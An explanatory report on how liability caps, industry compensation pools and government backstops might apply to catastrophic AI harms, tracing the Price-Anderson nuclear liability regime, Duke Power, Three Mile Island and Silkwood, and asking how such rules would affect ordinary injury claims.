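# Liability caps and industry compensation pools for AI catastrophes, and their effect on ordinary injury claims

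## What a lawsuit can and cannot pay for when AI causes harm

A liability cap legally limits what one defendant, or all defendants together, must pay for an event or a claim. A compensation pool is money that several companies contribute, before or after an accident, to pay anyone that one of them harms. United States law uses both for nuclear power accidents, and some lawyers and policy researchers want a similar arrangement for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) restates one such proposal. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would make developers of the most advanced systems liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents without proof of fault, limit the amount they owe, and shield everyone else in the supply chain from liability.

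AI companies acknowledge that such accidents are possible. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed the disclosure document that companies must publish before selling shares to the public. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover.

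Most of the injuries people are now suing over are much smaller. In a typical claim, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. Patients have also sued health insurers, alleging that AI systems wrongly denied them care. A routine AI injury is a harm of this size that falls on one person or firm and that an ordinary lawsuit can handle. A catastrophic AI harm is a loss from one event or defect that is too large for the responsible company and its insurers to pay.

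### How an injured person recovers money

Tort law requires people who wrongfully injure others to pay for the harm. In the United States, it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers.

In December 2021 an Amazon Alexa speaker suggested that a child push a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Haykel (2025) recounts the episode in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* and notes that fire officials had already warned the public about this stunt. To see how a claim would work, suppose the speaker had come from a smaller company, worth $20 billion, and the child had followed the advice and suffered severe burns.

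The family could sue for negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. It would have to prove that the company owed the child a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured the child. The duty is easy to prove because AI developers owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, as Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, explained in 2024. For breach, the family might show that the company never filtered out an already notorious stunt. For causation, it would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was of a kind the company could reasonably have anticipated.

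Product liability would be easier for the family to prove. They would need to show only that a commercial seller sold the speaker in a defective condition and that the defect caused the burns, without having to show carelessness. Courts began to adopt this rule in the 1960s, which made recovery "substantially easier", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). A speaker is plainly a product, but a chatbot on a website may not be. Haykel notes that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, although that may be starting to change. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds further gaps where a company uses a model only internally or publishes it for anyone to download.

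Product liability is one form of strict liability, under which a defendant pays however careful it was. Another form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will extend this second form to AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should not extend it, because a developer captures only part of the benefit of its models, and charging it for all of the harm would discourage useful work. Negligence is therefore likely to be the basis for most claims outside product law, and plaintiffs will have to show what the company did wrong in testing, release or monitoring.

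If the family wins, it can collect up to three kinds of damages. Economic damages cover measurable losses such as medical bills and lost future wages, assumed here to be $1 million. Non-economic damages compensate for pain, scarring and other losses without a market price, assumed to be $2 million. Together these make an award of $3 million. A court can add punitive damages only if the defendant behaved egregiously, for instance by ignoring repeated internal reports of the danger.

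Even this ordinary claim faces limits unrelated to catastrophes. Many states have restricted tort recovery since the 1980s. A state that capped non-economic damages at $500,000 would cut the family's award in half, to $1.5 million. An adult who was partly at fault could fare worse. In four states and the District of Columbia, Haykel writes, a plaintiff who bears even one percent of the fault recovers nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50 or 51 percent. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales, when nobody suffered bodily injury or property damage. This matters for large AI accidents because much of the cost of a long outage in payment systems, for example, could be lost revenue, which a lawsuit might not recover even from a company with unlimited funds.

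### Why a large enough loss goes unpaid

Suppose the same $20 billion company sells a model that helps run power stations and waterworks, and one defect causes failures at hundreds of sites on the same day. Insurers call this a correlated loss, meaning many claims that arise at once from a single cause. Deaths, injuries and property damage come to $200 billion. Every victim sues, proves negligence and wins.

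The company can pay ten cents on the dollar, so a victim with a $3 million judgment receives $300,000. If the burned child's family is still waiting for its money when the company enters bankruptcy, it also receives about a tenth. The true figure would probably be lower, because lenders with collateral collect first and much of an AI company's value lies in its software, reputation and staff. Trout points out that such assets can be hard to sell when a firm fails, and that employees can leave.

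The largest developers have far more money than the $20 billion company used as an illustration. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and holds $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could pay a $20 billion judgment several times over, but its cash would not cover $200 billion, and it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. In mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion liability, while many startups could not. Whether a company can cover the harm it causes therefore depends on the size of the loss relative to what the company can pay.

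Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages that a court would award. The shortfall hurts victims after an accident and gives the party less reason to prevent one. Shavell (1986) gave the first full account of this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He observed that a person with $30,000 of assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since $30,000 is the most that person can lose. Such people will therefore engage in too much risky activity and take too little care.

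The $20 billion company faces the same arithmetic. Suppose that the chance of the $200 billion disaster is 1 percent a year, and that a safety measure costing $150 million a year would halve it:

- The expected harm to the public falls from $2 billion to $1 billion a year, so the measure is plainly worth its price.
- The company's own expected payment, which can never exceed its $20 billion, falls from $200 million to $100 million under strict liability. It would spend $150 million to save $100 million, and a company that looked only at the money would decline.
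- Under negligence, a company that takes the measure may avoid liability altogether, if a court would regard the measure as reasonable care. It then saves the full $200 million, and the measure pays for itself.

Shavell proved in general that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful defendant pays nothing. But negligence does not eliminate the problem. If the measure cost $500 million, the public would still gain a net $500 million a year, yet the company would lose money on it under either rule. Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to argue for negligence, but he adds that the incentive is only as strong as the company's confidence that courts will recognize and reward the precautions that actually reduce risk. That confidence may be low with a technology this new.

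### How liability insurance divides a loss

A company can increase the money available to victims by buying liability insurance. It pays a premium, and the insurer agrees to pay damages the company owes, up to a policy limit. The company usually covers the first part of any loss itself. This part is called the retention and works much like the deductible on a car policy. Large companies buy coverage in layers from several insurers, each of which pays only after the layer below has run out.

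A company might have a retention of $10 million, a first layer of insurance of $40 million and a second layer of $450 million. The company pays all of the burned child's $3 million because it falls within the retention. On a $60 million judgment, the company pays $10 million, the first insurer $40 million and the second $10 million. In the $200 billion disaster, both insurers pay their limits and the victims gain $490 million, about a quarter of one percent of their loss.

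Policies also limit the payment for any single error, however many people sue over it. Trout gives the example of a data breach that affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. A policy with a limit of $5 million per claim would pay at most $5 million for all 50 suits combined. One defect in a widely used AI model could also lead to many lawsuits that share a single limit.

Insurers buy reinsurance, which means they pay other insurers to take over part of their losses. This spreads a large loss among more companies, so each insurer can offer higher limits. Insurance capacity, the total that insurers and investors will risk on a class of loss, is still finite. Trout estimates that no company's combined coverage exceeds $20 billion. If the example company could buy that much, its victims would collect $40 billion of their $200 billion. They might well get less, because Trout considers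 it almost certain that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

Insurance coverage is much better for small accidents. Cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks, as Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) explains, although some insurers are trying to limit their exposure.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy as much coverage as it can. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example insured against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to bear. For the $20 billion company, the share would be nine-tenths. Insurance also creates what economists call moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, unless the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly.

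### Caps, immunities, pools and government backstops

Neither the company nor its insurers can pay for the largest accidents, so lawmakers have looked for other arrangements. People often treat four of these as one in public debate, although each can exist without the others.

A cap limits how much a claimant can recover but does not bar the claim. State limits on non-economic damages work this way, without a compensation fund. Haykel suggests capping the damages an AI developer could owe if it passes an outside audit.

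An immunity bars the claim altogether. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have protected AI developers from suits over errors their systems make when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, developers would have had to publish detailed documentation. The professionals would have remained responsible, and the protection did not depend on any fund for victims.

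A compensation pool adds money and does not have to take away anyone's right to sue. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the industry finances, pays victims when the responsible party cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from that party. Oil spill law also limits what many spillers owe, but the fund could operate without that limit.

A government backstop is a public promise to pay losses above what private insurance and any pool cover. Trout (2024) proposed a mandatory federal program that would cover developers' disaster losses directly and charge each developer according to its risk. He preferred this to public reinsurance because the government could influence developers' incentives without going through insurers.

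Applied one at a time to the $200 billion disaster, with no private insurance, the four tools have very different effects:

| Tool | What the company owes | What victims collect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Cap of $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pool of $30 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Government backstop for all losses above $20 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |

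A cap takes money from victims when it is lower than what the company and its insurers could have paid. A cap of $50 billion would cost these victims nothing, since the company has only $20 billion to give them. But no cap adds money by itself, so legislators who want to cap liability and still compensate victims have to find the money elsewhere. This is why caps so often come with pools or backstops.

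These proposals need not affect the burned child's claim. A $15 billion cap on liability for one disaster is 5,000 times the $3 million her family seeks. But a statute might instead cap each person's damages, send every AI injury to a fund, or define a catastrophe so loosely that a single defective speaker qualifies. A federal statute could also displace state tort law, entirely or in part, depending on the drafting. The central dispute over these proposals is therefore whether rules written for a $200 billion disaster would change what the family can recover.

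## How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957, combines a liability cap with a compensation pool. Some lawyers and researchers want to adapt this arrangement for AI. After a nuclear accident, the damaged plant's insurance pays first. If that runs out, every company that operates a large reactor contributes, and nobody in the industry owes anything beyond those sums. The total was a little over $16 billion in July 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

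### Why Congress limited liability in 1957

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under license. The companies hesitated because profits were uncertain and a major accident, though it seemed very unlikely, could cause more damage than the industry and its insurers could pay for. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's review of this history in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), industry spokesmen told Congress that companies would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability.

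Insurers were willing to offer $60 million of coverage. No other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC. Insurers normally base prices on records of past accidents and spread the risk over many customers. Here they had a handful of reactors, no record of large losses and a worst case far beyond their experience. They therefore divided each policy among many companies, each liable only for its own percentage. American Nuclear Insurers, an association that still works this way, now writes all nuclear liability policies in the United States.

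Congress required operators to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million. If an accident cost more, the government would indemnify them, meaning that it would pay the damages they owed, up to another $500 million. Congress capped liability at the total of $560 million, and victims had no claim on anyone in the industry for damages above that.

It is hard to say how badly the industry needed the cap, because much of the evidence comes from companies that stood to benefit. By 1975, when Congress was considering a renewal, the large utilities were less certain that they would leave the industry without it, but smaller component makers, architects and engineers still considered renewal critical. An executive of Duke Power, a utility then building two plants in the Carolinas, later testified that he would recommend going ahead even without the Act, but that several suppliers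 had told him they would not take part unless it stayed in force. His testimony suggests that the cap mattered most to companies that earned a modest fee from each plant and could have lost everything in one accident.

### How an industry pool replaced federal money

Congress began to withdraw the federal money in 1965, when it required the government's share to fall by a dollar for every dollar of new private insurance. By 1975 insurers were offering $125 million and the government's share had fallen to $435 million, according to a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Library.

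The larger change came at the end of 1975, when Congress required operators of large reactors to pay a retrospective premium of $5 million per reactor if an accident used up the damaged plant's own insurance. The pool of these premiums grew with the number of reactors, and the government's share shrank to match. When the 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982, the pool could supply $400 million and private insurers $160 million. Together these equaled the $560 million cap, so the federal indemnity for large reactors ended.

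| Year | Insurance at the plant | Industry pool | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1975, before the pool | $125 million | None | $435 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion | None | $7.34 billion |
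| 2025 | $500 million | $15.76 billion | None | $16.26 billion |

The cap had stayed at $560 million for 25 years while inflation reduced its value. Arceneaux and colleagues put that value at about $5 billion in 1957 and only $1.48 billion in 1982, both in 2019 dollars. Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC now adjusts it for inflation at least every five years. Insurance at the plant has grown more slowly. It last rose on January 1, 2024, from $450 million to $500 million, according to the American Nuclear Society.

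The federal government still indemnifies some reactor operators. Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity, about a tenth the size of a typical commercial unit, remain under the original $560 million cap, of which the government pays up to $500 million. Universities that run research reactors can receive federal indemnity for damages above $250,000.

Congress wrote the Act as a temporary measure and has renewed it repeatedly, often changing the terms. The most recent renewal, which President Biden signed on March 23, 2024, as part of a package of spending bills, extended the Act from the end of 2025 to December 31, 2065 (ExchangeMonitor, *Second minibus bill signed; has Price-Anderson extension; 2024 federal budgets set*, 2024). The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear objected in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress had passed the extension "without a single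 hearing".

The NRC had favored keeping the Act, and its letter to Congress with the 2021 report recommended only modest changes. But a draft that the agency's chairman marked up that October proposed renewing the Act for just ten years, so that Congress could reconsider it as old reactors closed and new designs arrived. Congress can still amend the law at any time, but it no longer faces a deadline that forces it to review the amounts.

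### One accident, layer by layer

Suppose an accident at a single-reactor plant spreads radioactive material over several towns. All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so residents cannot claim on their own insurance and have to claim against the plant.

The plant's own policy covers the first $500 million. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this coverage in 2025. If claims come to $300 million, the insurers pay all of it and other operators contribute nothing. The $500 million is a limit for the whole life of the policy, so each payment reduces what remains for a later accident. American Nuclear Insurers can restore the full amount and has generally done so.

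Suppose claims reach $5 billion. The insurers pay their $500 million, and the pool covers the other $4.5 billion. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates. Owners owe an equal share for each reactor, about $47 million, regardless of where it is or how well they run it. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million for an accident at another company's plant.

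Operators can be required to pay the pool at most about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all. If a court finds that claims may exceed both the plant's insurance and this $15 billion, each operator owes a surcharge of up to 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor. That adds roughly $750 million and brings the total to $16.26 billion, which is the cap. An international fund, which the United States joined in 2008, could provide up to about $57 million more.

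Operators pay into the pool only after an accident, in annual installments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum installment at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

### When losses exceed the cap

An accident could cost more than $16.26 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates that plant owners had submitted when they applied to renew their licenses. For the most extreme accidents, the projected economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, where a tsunami disabled several reactors, caused more than $200 billion in damage.

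Take an accident that causes $32.5 billion in valid claims, about twice the cap:

- Injuries and deaths in the first months account for $4 billion.
- Cancers that appear years later account for $6 billion.
- Damage to homes, land and businesses accounts for $22.5 billion.

Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the companies and insurers can pay out no more than 15 percent of it, about $2.4 billion, until the court approves a plan for distributing the rest. The plan must reserve money for illnesses discovered later, because early claimants could otherwise use up all the money before the first cancers appeared.

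The Act does not fix each person's share, and the court may rank some kinds of claim above others. It could pay everyone the same fraction of their loss, or it could pay for injuries and illnesses in full and divide what remains among property owners. These examples exclude legal costs.

| Claimant | Proven loss | Equal fractions | Injuries paid first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident injured in the accident | $3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
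| Resident who develops cancer 20 years later | $1 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Family that loses its home | $400,000 | $200,000 | $111,000 |

The resident with cancer may find it hard to prove any loss. State law usually requires a plaintiff to show that radiation from the accident more likely than not caused the disease, and many people develop cancer for other reasons. In 1990, a presidential commission requested by Congress concluded that many deserving claims of this kind would fail under existing law, and it recommended special procedures for them. Congress held hearings but took no further action.

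Whether the cap leaves these victims worse off depends on what the plant's owner could have paid. Without the Act, an owner with $5 billion in assets and the same $500 million policy could pay at most 17 cents on the dollar, so the injured resident would receive about $508,000 instead of $1.5 million. An owner with $20 billion could pay 63 cents, or about $1.9 million, so the cap would cost the resident nearly $400,000. Victims might also have collected from the reactor's manufacturer and other suppliers, which the cap protects too.

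In an accident on the scale of Fukushima, $16.26 billion would cover about 8 percent of the losses, and victims would depend on Congress for the rest. In 1975 Congress promised to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate to protect the public" if damages exceeded the cap. In 1988 it restated the goal as full and prompt compensation for all valid claims and set up a procedure in which the NRC surveys the causes and the damage, and the president sends Congress an estimate of the losses, a compensation plan and possible sources of funding.

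Congress would then have to vote on any further payments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law names no source of funds for payments above the cap, and Arceneaux and colleagues describe the commitment as neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee. Earlier disasters suggest that Congress would probably act, though perhaps slowly. A ship's cargo of fertilizer exploded at Texas City in 1947, but Congress did not pass a relief act for the victims until 1955. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, Congress authorized full compensation within months.

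### What victims receive in exchange

Victims of a nuclear accident give up the right to collect more than the cap. In return, they get an easier claim against a defendant whose funding is already arranged.

Injured people can bring their claim against the plant's operator alone, without working out which company made the mistake. Exclusive liability, also called channeling, makes one party legally responsible for a class of harm and shields the others in the supply chain. Price-Anderson reaches much the same result through insurance. A company that supplied a faulty valve can still be legally responsible for an accident, but the operator's coverage pays on its behalf. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, this arrangement covered the plant's owners and the companies that had designed, equipped and maintained it.

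One federal court can hear all the cases from a nuclear accident. Three Mile Island led to more than 150 lawsuits in various courts, and Congress responded in 1988 by giving federal courts authority over every claim that arises from a nuclear incident. A defendant or the NRC can have a case moved from state court to federal court, where the judge still applies the state's injury law unless it conflicts with the Act. A single court can treat similar claims alike and protect people whose illnesses appear late, but a plaintiff who would prefer a local jury cannot prevent the move.

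The most valuable concession is a waiver of defenses. In 1966 many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove negligence. Congress did not want to replace state law, so it had operators and their insurers agree in advance to give up certain defenses. After a serious enough accident, they cannot argue that they were careful, that the victim was partly at fault or knowingly accepted the risk, or that a charity or government body is immune from suit. They also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the victim files within three years of discovering the injury and its cause, even if the accident happened decades earlier. The victim has to prove only that the accident caused the injury or damage, and how much it cost. Arceneaux and colleagues write that almost every state has since adopted strict liability for such accidents, so the waiver adds less than it once did.

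These benefits depend on triggers, the legal tests that decide which events fall under a special scheme. Price-Anderson has a low trigger for the federal court and a high one for the waiver:

- A "nuclear incident" is any occurrence in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause injury or damage. The definition sets no minimum loss, so it also takes in small radiation claims.
- An "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" is a release that the NRC finds to be substantial and to have caused, or be likely to cause, substantial damage outside the plant. The waiver applies only after such a finding.

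A person with a minor injury can therefore lose the choice of a state court without gaining the waiver. Victims may also lose punitive damages, which the Act restricts. District courts disagree about whether the restriction covers every case involving an operator with a federal indemnity agreement or only those in which the government would have to pay. The NRC asked Congress to settle the point.

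### Duke Power and the fair substitute

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near Duke Power's planned plants sued the company and the NRC's predecessor. They argued that Congress had no right to limit how much victims of a nuclear disaster could recover. They estimated that the $500 million of federal money would cover about 2.5 percent of the losses.

The district court agreed with them in 1977. Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarizes the ruling, which found two constitutional violations. The cap denied victims due process because it allowed their property to be destroyed without assured compensation. It also denied them equal protection because it made the few people living near an accident bear the losses from nuclear power, while everyone benefited from the electricity.

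The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in June 1978. No accident had happened, so the residents first had to show that the Act was already harming them. They pointed to the warm water and small amounts of radiation that the plants would release, and argued that nobody would build the plants without the cap. The Court accepted this, but the argument also weakened the residents' case because it helped show that Congress needed the cap to bring private companies into the industry. The Court treated the Act as an ordinary economic regulation, which the residents could defeat only by showing that Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally.

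The challengers had argued that $560 million bore no relation to the possible damage. Chief Justice Burger conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, because nobody could know what an accident would cost. He found the choice acceptable because experts thought an accident exceeding that amount was extremely unlikely and because Congress had committed itself to act if one occurred. A 1975 government study had estimated the chance of an accident causing about $14 billion in damage at one in a billion per reactor per year. The Environmental Protection Agency had criticized that study at length. The Court also rejected the claim that the cap would make operators careless, citing federal licensing and the losses a utility would suffer in an accident.

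The residents' last argument was that victims got nothing in return for the rights they lost. The Court declined to decide whether the Constitution requires anything in return, because it found that the Act offered a "reasonably just substitute" for an ordinary lawsuit. According to expert testimony, Duke Power, one of the largest utilities in the country, could have paid about $200 million in damages before it became insolvent. The Court added the $140 million of private insurance then available and found that victims would have had about $340 million to share without the Act, compared with $560 million under it.

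The Court also reasoned that in an ordinary bankruptcy, the first people to win judgments could empty the company's accounts and leave later victims with nothing. It quoted the NRC's chairman, who had told Congress that "it is collecting a judgment, not filing a lawsuit, that counts". The Act instead provided for a plan that reserved money for people who fell ill later. Victims could receive emergency payments without signing away their claims, and the waiver meant they did not have to argue over fault.

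All nine justices voted to reverse, but three of them would have done so without ruling on the cap. Justice Stewart thought the residents had no standing to sue over an accident that might never happen. Justices Rehnquist and Stevens thought the lower court had no authority to hear the case.

The Court's reasoning about a fair substitute is persuasive for a disaster that would bankrupt the defendant, but it would not justify reducing a claim the defendant could easily pay. Duke Power could have paid a $3 million judgment in full, so a victim with a claim that size would have gained only easier proof from the Act, and nothing from a fund larger than the company's assets. The Court also gave considerable weight to Congress's promise of further help. A cap without that promise would be harder to defend as a fair exchange, although the Court did not say it would be unconstitutional.

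### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

Nine months after the decision, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. It remains the largest nuclear power accident in the United States, and the only major one for which victims have relied on the Act. Insurers had $140 million available. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to advance them money for living expenses. The adjusters asked the families to return any unspent money, and the families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

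Larger claims took longer to resolve. In 1981 residents and businesses settled a class action over property damage and economic losses for $25 million, according to *Three Mile Island Litigation*, an account by Berger Montague, the law firm that led the case. Ordinary tort law often provides no compensation for purely financial losses, and because the parties settled, the case did not establish a right to it under the Act. The courts dismissed the claims of 1,990 plaintiffs who said that radiation had damaged their health, and in December 2002 their lawyers conceded that the case was over, as the Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* reported.

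The insurers had paid about $71 million by the time the last litigation ended in 2003. Claimants received $42 million, and the other $29 million, about 41% of the total, went to handling and contesting claims. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, which the Act did not cover because it excludes damage to the plant itself. The NRC later began requiring separate insurance for cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion at each site.

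The accident showed that insurers could quickly get money to people who had to leave their homes. It showed little about the rest of the system, because the payments used only about half of the plant's own insurance. No accident has exceeded that first layer of coverage. From 1957 through 2018, American Nuclear Insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses on all its policies, for 243 alleged incidents. That total is slightly more than the present limit for one site. No operator has paid a retrospective premium for another operator's accident, no court has had to divide the money among victims, and Congress has never had to decide whether to pay more.

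A five-day exercise in 2015, in which the NRC, other federal agencies, South Carolina and Duke Energy simulated a nuclear emergency, was the nearest thing to a rehearsal. It led to several follow-up tasks concerning the Act, though the NRC saw no need to change the law. Arceneaux and colleagues also examined whether operators could afford the retrospective premiums. Using financial data from 2018, they concluded that the companies they studied could bear annual assessments of $20 million to $50 million. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The current ceiling of $24.7 million per reactor is near the bottom of this range. But companies would have to pay after a disaster, when lenders and regulators might be scrutinizing every other reactor in the country more closely.

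## What nuclear liability law does to small radiation claims

Congress designed the Price-Anderson Act for catastrophes, but the Act also governs a lawsuit by one person who falls ill after exposure to radiation. It is therefore the closest precedent for how a cap on liability for AI disasters might affect ordinary claims. The dollar cap has never reduced anyone's award. The Act's other rules have mattered more, because they affect where a victim can sue, what counts as negligence and whether a jury can award punitive damages.

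### How one illness becomes a nuclear incident

The Price-Anderson Act covers any "nuclear incident", however small the loss. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* list the harms that qualify as injury, illness, death, property damage and loss of use of property. "Public liability" is any legal liability resulting from a nuclear incident, with exceptions such as workers' compensation claims by people employed at the site. A suit over public liability is a federal case, even if the only loss is one person's thyroid disease.

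The purpose of the broad wording is to keep small claims within the compensation scheme. After a large accident, thousands of people may have small losses, such as a week's wages, and a minimum for each claim would exclude them. Congress could have set a minimum for the accident as a whole, which would have avoided this exclusion, but it did not.

The Act can even apply where there is no reactor. A cancer researcher at the University of Pennsylvania developed a fatal tumor, and his widow blamed poor radiation protection in his laboratory. She argued that the Act had an unstated purpose narrower than its wording. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, rejected that argument in 2017. Judge Ambro's opinion for the court held that the Act governed her claims.

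### The higher threshold that Three Mile Island missed

The waiver of defenses, which spares victims from proving negligence, applies only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". When Congress created the waiver in 1966, insurers feared it would expose them to nuisance suits. They argued that ordinary tort law could handle minor accidents, whose victims do not need large payments quickly, according to background information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979). Congress added the extraordinary-occurrence threshold in response.

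The NRC applies numerical tests to the release of radiation and to the damage outside the plant, and an accident has to meet both:

- **Release:** Someone outside the plant received, or could have received, a dose above a set level, such as 20 rem to the whole body. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose that reflects its effect on the body.) Heavy contamination of at least 100 square meters of land also qualifies.
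- **Damage:** Five people die or enter the hospital with radiation injuries within 30 days, one person loses at least $2.5 million, or all victims together lose at least $5 million. Losses of $5,000 each by 50 people also qualify if the total reaches $1 million.

The 20-rem level was 40 times the yearly limit for members of the public in 1979. In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) ruled that Three Mile Island had not met the release test. The highest dose anyone received was probably about 0.075 rem. Its staff also calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever radiation was highest, and even that dose was below the threshold.

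The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) never ruled on damage because the accident did not meet the release test. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reports damages and expenses of more than 14 times the $5 million threshold. An accident can therefore disrupt thousands of lives and cost tens of millions of dollars without triggering the waiver, and the Act forbids courts to review the NRC's decision.

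In July 1979 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC on behalf of five local residents to declare the Three Mile Island accident extraordinary and revise the criteria for that finding. In 1985 the NRC proposed new criteria, with dose levels as low as 5 rem. Utilities objected that Congress had meant the waiver for serious accidents and that ordinary tort law could deal with the rest. The NRC accepted their arguments and rejected the petition in October 2000. In Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), one of the group's analysts responded sarcastically that residents with cancer would be "comforted" by the decision.

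The utilities had a reasonable argument for leaving minor accidents to ordinary law. But ordinary law does not fully govern these claimants' cases, because the defendant can still move them to federal court.

### Silkwood and the limit on punitive damages

The leading case on small radiation claims began at a plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma, where monitors repeatedly found plutonium on Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst, over three days in November 1974. The contamination had also spread to her apartment, and many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died days later in an unrelated car accident.

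Her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, under Oklahoma law. The jury awarded $500,000 for her injuries, $5,000 for her property and $10 million in punitive damages. An appeals court overturned all but the $5,000 for property. It held that workers' compensation was the only remedy for her injuries, and that the punitive award interfered with federal control of nuclear safety.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), five Supreme Court justices reversed the decision on punitive damages. Price-Anderson did not cover the plant, because the government had not yet required plutonium plants to carry nuclear insurance. But the majority concluded from the Act's history that Congress had expected people injured by radiation to use state tort law, including punitive damages, unless Congress expressly said otherwise. The majority admitted there was some tension in barring states from regulating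 nuclear safety directly while letting their juries punish unsafe conduct, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

The four dissenters considered the result incoherent. They argued that Congress had kept states out of nuclear safety largely because states lacked the expertise, and that a jury was no better qualified. The objection had some force, since an NRC investigation had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. Other evidence was less favorable to the company, including testimony that it had not kept exposures as low as it reasonably could. The parties settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

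In 1988 Congress barred courts from awarding punitive damages for a nuclear incident against any defendant on whose behalf the federal government must pay under an indemnity agreement. Without this rule, taxpayers could end up paying damages meant to punish a company.

The restriction applies only to later incidents, so it did not protect the defendants in the Three Mile Island cases. In October 1995 the Third Circuit ruled that residents could seek punitive damages, which both the plant's insurance and the industry pool could pay, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *TMI Plaintiffs Can Seek Damages* (1995).

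### Federal dose limits as the standard of care

Juries normally decide what counts as reasonable care under state law. In 1991, the Third Circuit held that state law could not set this standard for nuclear operators because federal regulators controlled radiation safety. The court still had to decide which federal rules applied to the Three Mile Island injury claims.

The residents relied on a rule that operators must keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", given the available technology and the cost of improvements. In *In Re TMI*, Scirica (1995), writing for the court, rejected this as the standard of care. He reasoned that a jury applying it would in effect be deciding an ordinary negligence case, and that each plant could face a different standard. The court instead adopted the numerical limits in federal regulations. One capped the yearly dose for a member of the public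 at 0.5 rem, and another limited the concentration of radioactive material at the plant's boundary.

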